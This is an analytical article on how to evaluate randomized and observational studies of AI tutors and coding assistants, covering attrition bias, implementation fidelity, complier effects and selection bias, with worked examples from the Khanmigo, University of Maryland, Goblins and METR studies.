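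Developers who did take part could still keep tasks out of the random assignment. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six would take nine hours each and the other four would take four hours each, cutting the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI speeds up least, the trial will find a saving of 10%, which is correct for those tasks but far too low for the developer's work as a whole.

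Other losses happened after random assignment and count as ordinary attrition. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If developers abandon the tasks that would have taken longest, the average time without AI will be too short, and AI will again look less useful than it is. Times were also less reliable for developers who worked on something else while an AI agent completed a task.

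METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the time AI saves. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial they were wrong about the overall effect. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster may also have causes besides better tools, since the second trial probably had a different selection of tasks and only some of the original developers came back.

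METR considered several new designs. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from picking tasks with the random assignment in mind. But half of them would have to give up AI completely, so even more might refuse, and the result would be less precise. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving every developer the same task would prevent them from choosing their own.

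METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, compares two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Participants were randomly assigned one of the models and had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

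Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. A company can use such a trial to decide whether to pay for a newer model, but not to find out whether its developers would work faster or slower without AI. Schools may face the same choice between trial designs as students come to depend on chatbots. A trial comparing two AI tutors would be easier to recruit for, but it could not show whether both harm learning.

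### What researchers can do about missing people

The simplest remedy is to use records that somebody collects anyway. A student who gives up on an AI tutor in October will usually still take the state test in May, and the district will have the score. The tutor's own records can't replace that score, because they end when the student stops using it and don't cover the comparison group. To estimate productivity gains another way, METR has looked at 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with an AI coding tool. The transcripts show what people did with AI, but researchers still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it relies on people's guesses about their own work, and participants in the 2025 trial guessed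 wrong.

Where no records exist, researchers can pay a random sample of people to take the final test. The WWC doesn't count people as lost if researchers leave them out at random. In the coding class, researchers could have picked 1,000 students at random and paid them to take the exam, whatever their score. If 90% in each group had agreed, attrition would have been 10% instead of 54%. The margin of error would have risen from about ±0.08 SD to ±0.13 SD, but this would have been worthwhile, because collecting more volunteers' scores doesn't reduce bias.

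Researchers can also adjust for differences that they measured before the trial. In the opening example, if a pretest separated strong from weaker students, researchers could compare strong students with strong students (80 against 80) and weaker with weaker (60 against 60), and the false effect would disappear.

But suppose the 20 weaker students who left the tutor group would have averaged 54, and the 30 who stayed average 64. If all 50 had the same pretest score, adjusting for that score can't correct for the difference between them. The adjusted estimate still compares the 30 who stayed with all 50 weaker students in the comparison group, who average 60, so it shows a false gain of four points.

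The What Works Clearinghouse gives a trial with high attrition no more than its middle rating, however well the researchers adjust. Under the cautious limit, they must usually also show that the groups they analysed differed by no more than 0.25 SD at the start. For the coding class, the groups would therefore have to be similar among the 2,668 students who took the exam, even if they were well matched among all 5,831 who were randomly assigned.

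Researchers can also calculate the best and worst results the missing people could have produced. In the coding class, exam scores run from 0 to 100. If every missing student in the GPT-4 group would have scored 0 and every missing student in the comparison group 100, the offer lowered scores by about 55 points. If those scores were reversed, the offer raised them by about 53. These bounds require no assumptions about who left, but with so many students missing, they are too wide to be useful.

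Researchers can narrow the bounds if they assume that the offer discouraged some students from taking the exam and encouraged none. The 4.3-point gap in exam participation then means that about 97 of the 1,089 comparison students who took the exam would have skipped it if they had been offered GPT-4. Nobody knows which 97, so researchers estimate the effect twice, once without the highest 97 scores and once without the lowest 97. Without the highest, the comparison group averages about 84.8, and the offer seems to raise scores by 2.2 points. If the lowest 97 average 40 points, the group averages about 90.6 without them, and the offer seems to lower scores by 3.6 points.

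A range from −3.6 to 2.2 is far more informative than one from −55 to 53, but it covers only students who would have taken the exam either way. It also assumes that the offer of GPT-4 encouraged nobody to take the exam, which may be wrong. Among 180 students from the least developed countries, 42.3% of those offered GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 27.5% of the others. That difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is a reason to doubt the assumption.

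### Objections to a fixed limit

Any fixed limit will separate trials that are almost identical. Under the cautious limit, a trial with 20% overall loss passes with a gap of 5.4 points and fails with a gap of 5.5, although the potential bias is nearly the same. The tolerance of 0.05 SD is also a judgement. *The WWC Attrition Standard* (Deke and Chiang, 2017) found that the limits depend more on this tolerance than on the model's other assumptions, and suggests that defining tolerable bias better may be the most productive improvement.

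*Assessing Attrition Bias* defends the figure with an example. If a trial reports that a programme moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, an effect of 0.25 SD, a bias of 0.05 SD could mean that the student really reaches only the 58th. That error is small for an effect of this size, but the developers of Tutor CoPilot expect a full year of use to raise scores by only 0.024 SD. A trial of such a tool could have low attrition by the WWC's definition and still have a potential bias about twice as large as the expected effect.

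Still, the objection doesn't justify abandoning limits, because reviewers who judged each trial individually would already know its result and could be more lenient when they liked it. The earlier WWC rule, which allowed 20% overall attrition and a seven-point gap between groups, had no basis in theory or data. The current limits come from a model whose assumptions anyone can check and change. Readers who find a yes-or-no verdict too crude can calculate the potential bias and compare it with the reported effect.

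The model's assumptions about who leaves are a more serious weakness. In the second version of the opening example, both groups lost 20%, so the trial would pass both limits even though the false effect was five points, or 0.5 SD. The WWC's calculation assumes that the same kind of person tends to leave both groups, with the tendency somewhat stronger in one. That was roughly true in the three trials it is based on, all of which predate chatbots. It may not be true in an AI trial if weaker students give up on the tutor while ambitious students in the comparison group leave to find AI elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by comparing the pretest scores of students who left with those of students who stayed, separately in each group. If the students who left were weaker than average in one group and stronger in the other, the result may be badly biased even though the loss rates look acceptable.

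## Whether the tool was delivered and used

Suppose a trial finds that students offered an AI tutor score no higher than students who weren't offered it. The tutor may be useless, or it may be good but hardly anyone opened it. A school should probably drop the tutor in the first case and try to get students to use it in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers measure implementation fidelity, which is how closely a tool is delivered and used as its designers intended.

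### The parts of fidelity

Researchers usually distinguish five parts of fidelity. Because an AI tutor can store every message, they can measure some of these parts from its logs far more cheaply than by sending observers into classrooms.

| Part | What it means for an AI tutor | What chat logs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Whether teachers and the tutor follow the plan, for example by giving hints before answers | The tutor's settings and replies, but not what the teacher does |
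| Amount | How many sessions and minutes students get | Nearly all of it, though a student can leave a window open and do nothing |
| Quality | How good the explanations and the teacher's support are | The explanations, if someone who knows the subject reads them |
| Responsiveness | How far students engage with the help | What students type, but not what they think |
| Difference from the comparison group | How far the two groups' teaching really differs | Almost nothing, because the comparison group is not on the platform |

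Logs often show very little use. *Access is Not Enough* reports two randomized trials in which elementary students used an AI literacy platform either alone or with a human tutor whose job was to keep them engaged. Although the sessions had dedicated time, nearly half of the students assigned to work alone never used the platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. According to *One Click Away*, the human tutors increased use but not achievement.

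Adherence is hard to measure when there is no fixed plan. In the 19-university trial, Li and colleagues encouraged instructors to refine their AI tools as students gave feedback, so an instructor who rewrote the tutor's instructions in week five was doing what the researchers wanted. Researchers can check whether such a tool worked as its instructor intended, such as by asking guiding questions, but they can't compare it with a standard version.

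Fidelity data can help explain a trial's result, but dropping the classes that hardly used the tool would compromise the random assignment.

### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

To get from the intention-to-treat estimate to the complier effect, let c be the share of people who use the tool only because of the offer. Everyone else would either use the tool in both groups or use it in neither. If the offer makes no difference to these other people,

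effect of the offer = c × effect on compliers + (1 − c) × 0

As long as the offer puts nobody off using the tool, c is the difference in take-up between the two groups. The complier effect is therefore

complier effect = effect of the offer ÷ (take-up with the offer − take-up without it)

The key assumption is the zero in the first formula, which means that the offer affects outcomes only through use of the tool. Statisticians call it the exclusion restriction. It fails if, say, a teacher who gets an AI tutor stops setting her own exercises, because students who never open the tutor then lose practice too. If the offer changes these other people's outcomes by an average of d, the calculation gives

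calculated complier effect = true complier effect + d × (1 − c) ÷ c

Low take-up makes this error larger. Suppose the offer lowers scores by 0.05 SD among students whose use of the tool it doesn't change. If 90% of students are compliers, the calculated effect is wrong by less than 0.01 SD. If only 15% are, the error is 0.28 SD, which is larger than most true effects of educational software.

Low take-up also makes an effect harder to detect. If 15% of students use a tutor that raises its users' scores by 0.20 SD, offering it raises the average score by only 0.03 SD. A trial that randomizes individuals then needs about 17,400 students in each group, instead of the 393 it would need if every student offered the tutor used it. Dividing the estimated effect of the offer by the take-up rate gives a larger number, but the margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the evidence is no stronger.

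Researchers must also decide what counts as use. If they count only students with at least ten sessions as users, the assumption fails again, because the offer may also have helped students who had nine.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, reports one of the most detailed studies of how students use an AI tutor. The trial ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades, and these students in the chosen grades spent the session practising on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The draw covered 53 grades, 28 with the programme and 25 without.

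Khan Academy used each student's latest score on the MAP test to choose suitable exercises. Students could open Khanmigo with one click from the exercise page. It was set up to respond with hints and questions rather than answers.

The remaining grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software without a conversational AI. In these sessions, four schools used only such software, ten combined it with other teaching, and four used none. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy and Khanmigo together with a mix of ordinary remedial teaching and other practice software.

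Being assigned to the programme raised MAP mathematics scores by an average of 0.06 SD per school year over the two years, with a margin of error of about ±0.07 SD. The estimated gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for any gain is moderate. A more precise analysis by term gives a gain of 0.04 SD per term, with a p-value of 0.051 under a method suited to small numbers of clusters.

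MAP scores also determined which exercises students practised, so the test may favour the programme. The researchers registered Tennessee's state test as a second main outcome, and its results should show whether the gains extend to a test with no link to the platform.

Students left remedial classes once their scores improved, and by the final term 40% of the students in the analysis no longer attended. Oreopoulos and Low still counted them. If the programme worked, it would have moved some students out of remedial classes sooner, and dropping them would have removed some of its successes. With everyone included, the students assigned to the programme had started 0.04 SD behind the others, a gap that could be due to chance. But among students still attending, the starting gap was 0.09 SD and statistically significant.

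Including everyone makes the estimate smaller, because it averages over students who no longer had the sessions. In the second year, students assigned to the programme were in remedial classes for about 61% of the terms in the analysis. Dividing the 0.08 SD gain by this share gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. This calculation assumes that only current participation matters. If students keep some benefit after leaving, 0.14 SD is too high.

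### What the Tennessee students did with the tutor

The programme changed what students did in the sessions. Those assigned to it averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, compared with almost none in the other grades. Attendance was 94% in both groups. Students still in remedial classes averaged 38 minutes. That was between a fifth and a third of the scheduled time. Assemblies, tests, absences and other interruptions took up the rest.

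Use of Khanmigo was much lower. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercise records for 563 students with active accounts in the second year. 96% of them messaged the tutor at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type:

| Type of message | Share |
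|---|---|
| A number or short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Students averaged 0.9 messages per exercise session over about 100,000 sessions. Each student sent an average of roughly 160 messages over the year, and about 23 of these contained a question or some reasoning. A few heavy users raise the average, so most students sent fewer.

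The bare answers show how hard it is to judge responsiveness from logs. Khanmigo asks short questions, so a student who types "12" may be doing what the designers wanted or may be guessing. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that they can't tell which from their data.

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to open automatically shortly after the exercise page loaded, so students no longer had to click to open it. The researchers found no change in how often students messaged it. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that the extra click was not the main obstacle to use. Khan Academy later redesigned the tutor to take a more active part in practice.

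The trial is also a good example of the exclusion restriction failing. If researchers attribute the programme's whole effect to chats with Khanmigo, one extra chat a week appears to raise scores by 0.040 SD, which is hard to believe because a chat averaged about four student messages. The estimate also includes the gains from half an hour of weekly practice, which came with the same assignment.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from practice. Students in the second year averaged 10.8 hours on the platform. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI range from 0.0047 to 0.0086 SD per hour, so that much use would be expected to produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The observed gain was 0.08 SD, so students could have gained that much without the AI tutor.

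Their explanation is plausible, but the trial does not rule out others. The second-year gain has a margin of error of about ±0.08 SD. Once the predicted gain from practice is subtracted, Khanmigo's contribution could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.11 SD, so it may have helped or harmed these students a little. The earlier estimates also come from non-randomized comparisons. The logs make a large effect unlikely, since few students had much contact with Khanmigo.

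### The study assistant at the University of Maryland

In Tennessee, both the use of the tool and the gain were modest. The University of Maryland trial found a large loss, though students there used the tool very little. The university had built a Virtual Study Assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer students' questions from their own course materials. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study the assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students.

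The University of Maryland's recruitment notice, *AI Pilot Research Study*, invited instructors who taught one section of a multi-section course. At least two instructors of the same course had to agree to take part, though the trial also ended up including instructors of similar courses. It included 30 instructors and 2,379 students, and in autumn 2025 a random draw gave the assistant to 15 of the instructors.

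Instructors who had the assistant chose which materials it could draw on. According to Bartanen, they received guides, suggested talking points and a weekly email about how much their students used it. Nobody had to use the assistant. By default, it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term.

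*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports that, among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, which would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 36th percentile. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students.

Activity on the course website fell even more. In the same sections, page views fell by 0.37 SD, days of activity by 0.51 SD, and recorded participation by 0.90 SD. Participation includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments.

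The evidence on grades is weaker when the analysis also includes pairs of similar courses. The October 2026 version of the paper reports a loss in grades of 0.27 SD across all courses. Another version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a loss of 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10% level. The effects on participation were similar with and without these pairs.

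Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those users had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, often around exam dates. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on a student's own work.

### Why use of the assistant cannot explain the loss

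If the assistant lowered grades only through use, all of the harm fell on the 15% who used it:

−0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

A loss of 2.5 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to below the first percentile. If students who opened the assistant once were unharmed, the loss among the rest would be about 4 SD. The same calculation for participation gives a loss of 6 SD for users. Asking a chatbot occasional questions can't plausibly do this much damage.

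Take-up may have been higher in the sections used to estimate the 0.37 SD loss, since the 15% figure covers all students with access. But higher take-up would not make the explanation plausible. Even if every student had used the assistant, the loss per user would have been 0.37 SD, about twice the loss in the Turkish trial, where students practised with a chatbot in class.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, focuses his critique on how few students used the AI assistant. He considers this the study's most important finding and notes that the abstract omits it. He also objects to the word "tutoring", since most students who used the assistant asked it isolated questions. Bartanen argues that when so few people use a tool, we would almost certainly expect no detectable effect, so large losses are a reason to doubt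 the result. If the losses are real, assignment to the assistant must have affected students in some way other than through their use of it.

The last step is right, and it rules out calculating a complier effect. It does not invalidate the intention-to-treat estimate, which requires no assumption about how the offer works and includes any effect on students who ignore the assistant. But it is hard to explain how an assistant that most students ignored could have lowered their grades.

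The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a summary for staff, states that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. The arithmetic makes this nearly unavoidable. Even if the 15% who used it had lost a full SD, the other 85% would have had to lose about 0.26 SD on average to produce an overall loss of 0.37 SD. The finding confirms that the gap extended to whole classes, but it doesn't show what caused it.

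### A change in the course

Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI tutor may displace existing learning activities. For example, instructors may have answered fewer questions or set fewer discussions because they expected the assistant to help. The recruitment notice had listed fewer repetitive questions in office hours as a benefit. Students may also have taken an official assistant as a sign that AI was acceptable and turned to other chatbots, which the assistant's logs would not record. In a passage that Bartanen quotes, the researchers write that readers must consider the wider AI environment.

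The fall in participation fits this explanation, but it could mean either that students did less of the work instructors set or that instructors set less. If one instructor sets five online quizzes and another sets 15, the first instructor's students will have less recorded participation however hard they work.

The researchers also surveyed students. In classes with the assistant, users were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructor fewer course questions and sending fewer messages. Students chose whether to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed anyway. More importantly, a change among 15% of students can't explain a loss across whole classes.

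Homework scores are some evidence against the idea that students turned to other chatbots. If students had used ChatGPT for their assignments, we would expect their homework scores to rise, as practice scores did in Turkey, but Liu and colleagues found that homework scores stayed the same or fell. Students could still have used other chatbots if they used them only to study, or if they also missed more assignments.

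### Chance differences between instructors

The alternative explanation is that random assignment happened to give the assistant to instructors who graded more strictly or used the course website less. This can easily happen with only 30 instructors, and one strict grader would lower the grades of about 80 students.

Chance could realistically explain the result for grades, since a trial of this size has a margin of error of about ±0.33 SD. Comparing similar courses should narrow that margin, but limiting the comparison to sections of the same course leaves fewer instructors. The result for all courses, a loss of 0.29 SD, is consistent with the rough ±0.33 SD estimate. It is significant only at the 10% level, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 to 0.18 SD.

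Chance is a weaker explanation for the 0.90 SD fall in participation. Instructors differ greatly in how much they use a course website, but even if these differences accounted for 80% of the variation in participation, the margin of error would be about ±0.64 SD. This calculation is approximate, and one or two unusually busy course websites could distort an average across 15 instructors. Still, the fall makes it more likely that the two groups of courses ran differently for some reason connected with the assistant.

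We can put a number on Bartanen's doubt. Suppose a reader thinks beforehand that offering a tool this rarely used will probably change grades by less than 0.2 SD in either direction, and that the most likely effect is zero. This corresponds to a bell curve with an SD of 0.10. If the trial's estimate is −0.29 SD with a standard error of 0.165, the reader should give it a weight of

0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.165²) ≈ 0.27

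The reader's new best estimate is then 0.27 × −0.29, or about −0.08 SD. A reader who thinks adding an assistant often changes how instructors teach might start with a curve twice as wide, and would end at about −0.17 SD. Both readers should now think harm is more likely than benefit, but neither should expect a loss of 0.37 SD if the university repeats the trial.

### What would decide between the explanations

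The easiest test is to look at the same instructors' earlier semesters. If the students of instructors who later got the assistant already had lower grades and less recorded participation than other students in the autumn of 2024, the gap comes from the instructors. If the two groups were similar until the assistant arrived, a change in the courses is a much more likely explanation. Li and colleagues used earlier terms this way in the 19-university trial.

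Researchers can also test how easily chance produces such a gap, without assuming a bell curve. If a trial has ten pairs of instructors who teach the same course, and one instructor is drawn by lot from each pair, the draw has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible outcomes. Researchers treat each outcome as if it were the real draw and calculate the gap between the two groups. Chance is a good explanation if 200 of the 1,024 gaps are at least as large as the gap the trial found, and a poor one if only five are.

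A common exam with shared marking would remove differences in how strictly instructors grade. To interpret the participation figures, researchers need to divide each student's activity by the number of quizzes, discussions and assignments their instructor set. If students in both groups completed 80% of the activities they were set, participation fell because instructors set fewer activities.

The strongest test would be a second semester in which the two groups of instructors swap. In the first semester, the gap between the groups is the lasting difference between the instructors plus the effect of the assistant. In the second, it is the same lasting difference minus the effect. Therefore

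effect of the assistant = (first gap − second gap) ÷ 2

If the first group's grades are 0.37 SD lower in both semesters, the assistant has no effect. If they are 0.37 SD lower in the first and 0.37 SD higher in the second, the assistant accounts for the whole loss. If the gap shrinks from 0.37 to 0.17 SD, the assistant lowers grades by 0.10 SD and the instructors account for the other 0.27 SD. The method works only if instructors go back to their old way of teaching when they lose the assistant.

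A swap would show whether adding the assistant harms students, but not how. To find out how, researchers could add a group of instructors who get the assistant and agree to keep their existing activities and office hours. If grades fell as much in that group, the cause would probably be how students respond to having the assistant. If they didn't, the university could avoid the harm by asking instructors to keep teaching as they had.

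For now, the university has not made the assistant more widely available. Rice, also an author of the paper, told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had produced no clear findings and that the university needed to understand what would make such tools effective.

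## Comparing heavy users with light users

Companies that sell AI tutors seldom have a randomized trial to show a school, but they do have logs of who used the product, and often test scores as well. Many therefore report that students who used the tool more learned more. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Students who used the tool a lot scored higher than students who used it little.
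2. Without the tool, both groups would have scored the same.
3. Therefore the tool raised the heavy users' scores.

Logs and test scores can show that heavy users scored higher than light users, but the two groups would usually have scored differently even without the tool, because whatever leads students to use it tends to affect their scores too. A motivated student does more exercises on the platform and also more of her other homework. A student who is already good at mathematics has less reason to give up. A teacher who sets aside an hour a week for the tool may be better organized in general. The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is, for instance if teachers assign it mainly to students who have fallen behind.

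If Y(0) is a student's score without the tool, and the light users never opened it, then

gap in scores = effect on heavy users + (average Y(0) of heavy users − average Y(0) of light users)

The part in brackets is the selection bias, which a company can't calculate from its logs.

### The five-percent problem

Results for heavy users may also describe very few students. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) examined studies of mathematics practice software. Khan Academy's researchers had reported an effect size of 0.26 SD across 99 districts for students who used the program as recommended, at least 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students did so. Studies of three similar products, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, reported effects of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.14 SD for students who followed the recommendations, and Holt writes that the share who did was similarly low.

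If the 0.26 SD gain was entirely real and the other students gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 SD. A district that expected an average gain of 0.26 SD would be overestimating it by a factor of about 21.

Several of Holt's explanations for low use are also reasons to doubt that the software caused the gains. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of the program Zearn were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from high-income areas, although the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. Another study found that heavy users of Zearn were more likely to believe they could improve at mathematics. Its researchers credited the program, but Holt points out that students who already believed this may have chosen to practise more. He also suggests that the 5% might have done as well with pencil and paper. Having broadband, or being back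 in the classroom after the pandemic closures, could affect both how much students practised and how much they progressed, but the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, noted that it had no data on either for the students in the Khan Academy study.

### The Goblins study

Goblins is a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor that helps students step by step through text, speech and a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in the 2025–26 school year. The nonprofit Accelerate commissioned the Goblins evaluation and several others that year, which together covered about 21,000 students in 14 states (*Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test*, 2026). Its research partner for Goblins was EDSI, a University of Maryland centre whose director, Jing Liu, also led the trial of the university's study assistant.

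In this study, teachers decided which problems to assign and to whom, with no randomization. They were supposed to use Goblins with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it. Students who solved more than 50 problems over the year, or about two a week, scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end mathematics test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all, Barshay reports. Accelerate equated this to about three additional months of learning.

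Goblins describes the study as a comparison of users with similar classmates who had the same teachers. That would remove differences between teachers, but not between students. If a teacher assigns everyone three problems a week, the students who have solved fewer than 50 by May will include those who were often absent, made little effort or got stuck, all of which would lower their test scores anyway. Measuring use by problems solved may also be worse than measuring it by minutes, because able students solve more problems in the same time.

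The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. Altman, the company's chief executive, writes in *What Makes Goblins' Pedagogy So Effective?* that two problems take about five minutes. At that rate, 50 problems take about two hours, and a gain of 0.11 SD is about 0.05 SD per hour, at least six times the estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Students above the threshold solved more than 50 problems, but even if they averaged 100, the gain per hour would be three to six times those estimates. Goblins may teach better than older software, and teachers may have used its reports to improve their lessons. Still, part of the 0.11 SD probably comes from differences between the students who became heavy users and those who didn't.

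Altman claims much more than the evidence supports. According to him, the University of Maryland concluded that two problems a week are as powerful as the difference between a mediocre teacher and the district's best, or about 0.24 SD. That is more than twice the figure Barshay reports, and Altman presents it as an effect of the product.

Goblins' own analysis found about three extra months of learning for students who solved one or two problems a week and more than six months for those who solved ten. Selection could produce this pattern even if the tool had no effect. If motivated students solve more problems, each band of heavier users will contain a larger share of motivated students than the band below. Goblins makes the same objection on a page criticizing a rival product, Edia, where it says usage in Edia's chart was "self-selected".

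Goblins also claims about twelve times the reach of Khan Academy, but it uses a much lower threshold. In Deer Valley, 55% of students reached the level of use that Goblins links to gains, about five minutes a week, while 4.7% of students in the Khan Academy study reached that product's level of about 30 minutes. Only 6% of the Deer Valley students used Goblins for at least 30 minutes a week, so at the same threshold the two products reached almost the same share. Getting half of all students to do even a little regular practice is still an achievement. If those students truly gained 0.11 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across the district would be about 0.055 SD.

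Accelerate has been more careful. It promised in advance to publish a synopsis of every study. This guards against hiding bad results, but not against selection by usage. It designed the studies as quasi-experiments to meet ESSA Tier 2 requirements, and now hopes to commission a randomized trial of Goblins.

### What a matching pretest can and cannot rule out

The What Works Clearinghouse requires every quasi-experiment to show that its groups were similar before the tool could have made much difference. Its rule depends on the size of the gap at baseline:

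| Baseline gap between the groups | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 SD | The study passes |
| More than 0.05 and up to 0.25 SD | The study passes only if the researchers adjust for the gap |
| More than 0.25 SD | The study fails, even with an adjustment |

Researchers usually compare heavy and light users' starting points with a pretest in the same subject. The pretest can be broader than the final test but not narrower, so a general mathematics pretest is acceptable for an algebra outcome, but not the reverse. To adjust for a gap in pretest scores, researchers can use regression or match heavy users with light users who had similar scores.

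Adjustment does not fully remove even a measured gap, because pretest scores contain random error. Suppose heavy users start ahead and would have stayed equally far ahead without the tool. If the pretest's reliability is r, a standard regression adjustment leaves

remaining bias = (1 − r) × baseline gap

With the WWC's minimum reliability of 0.60 and largest permitted gap of 0.25 SD, the remaining bias is 0.10 SD, nearly as large as the Goblins result. Raising the reliability to 0.90 reduces the bias to 0.025 SD.

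Heavy and light users with the same pretest scores can still differ in motivation. Suppose 100 heavy users and 100 light users of a useless tutor all score 60 in August, on a test with an SD of 20 points. This year, 70 of the heavy users are motivated, but only 30 of the light users are. Motivated students gain ten points by May and the others gain four. The heavy users then average 68.2 and the light users 65.8, so the tutor falsely appears to raise scores by 2.4 points, or 0.12 SD. Because the groups had the same average in August, the study passes the WWC's baseline test without any adjustment.

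Pretests capture some motivation, because students who worked hard in earlier years usually have higher scores. But they miss anything that has changed since, such as a new private tutor or a sudden wish to get into a selective high school.

Researchers can reduce these biases by using the average practice time of each student's classmates instead of the time each student chose to practise. *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, by Khan Academy's head of efficacy research, Yamkovenko, describes a study that did this. The researchers followed 214,000 students and 11,000 teachers over three years, according to a passage quoted by the newsletter On EdTech (2026). They asked whether scores rose in years when a teacher's classes practised more. This comparison removes the lasting differences between students and between teachers.

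The remaining risk is that something else changed in the same year. Yamkovenko reports that changes in mathematics practice were unrelated to reading scores, which is evidence against a general improvement in teaching. But that check would not detect the effect of a new mathematics coach who recommended Khan Academy and also improved mathematics lessons.

The study projects a gain of 0.085 SD for 30 minutes of practice a week, about a third of the 0.26 SD in the earlier study of heavy users. The two studies covered different students and made different comparisons, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that comparing individual users can greatly exaggerate the effect of practice.

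### Adjusting for use within a randomized trial

The same bias can return in a randomized trial if researchers adjust for how much people used the tool. Suppose they randomly assign 100 students to an AI tutor and 100 to plain practice software. Each group has 50 motivated students, who will score 80, and 50 others, who will score 60. Neither program affects scores, so both groups average 70.

With the plain software, only the motivated students practise for more than 30 minutes a week. The AI tutor is more fun, so 30 of the other students in its group also practise that much. Among students who practise for more than 30 minutes, the tutor group averages 72.5 and the comparison group 80. Among students who practise less, both groups average 60. Adjusting for practice time therefore makes the tutor look harmful when it isn't, because the heavy users in the tutor group are less motivated on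 average than those in the comparison group.

Adjustment can also hide a real benefit. If a tutor raises scores by getting students to practise more, a comparison of students with the same practice time leaves out that gain.

Statisticians call a variable endogenous if the tool may have affected it. When researchers adjust for one, the WWC uses an analysis without it or asks them for unadjusted averages. Trials of chatbots, including one by MIT and OpenAI researchers that adjusted for usage time, face the same problem.

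Splitting a randomized trial's results by usage also fails to show whether heavier use caused larger gains. Results for America, which catalogues education programmes, describes a 2024 randomized trial in which coaches helped teachers use Khan Academy. Students in grades 3 to 6 in participating classrooms scored 0.171 SD higher than students whose teachers did not use it. The catalogue attributes the gains to classrooms that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week. Random assignment can support the overall result, but not the claim about 35 minutes, because nobody randomly chose which classrooms would reach that level, and those that did may have had more committed teachers.

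### Trials that vary the amount

Researchers can learn how much use is best by randomizing the amount. Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues (2023) ran a trial in which computer-assisted learning replaced different amounts of traditional homework. A low level of computer work was better than none, but a higher level added nothing or did harm. A comparison of heavy and light users could easily have missed this, because the most motivated students might have done the most computer work and scored well anyway. For the same reason, researchers running such a trial must compare students by the amount of work assigned rather than the amount done.

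When researchers can't control how much people use a tool, they can encourage a randomly chosen group to use it more. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* reports a trial in 83 residential government middle schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. Teachers had often put off Khan Academy sessions because nobody was responsible for them. According to J-PAL, the researchers randomly chose 28 schools to get a dedicated person in charge of the computer lab.

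If such support adds ten hours of practice a year and raises scores by 0.08 SD, the estimated gain is 0.008 SD per hour. Like the complier effect, this estimate is valid only if the support raises scores solely by increasing use. In India, the support was also meant to improve the quality of the sessions, so the estimate would attribute some of the benefit of better supervision to the extra hours.

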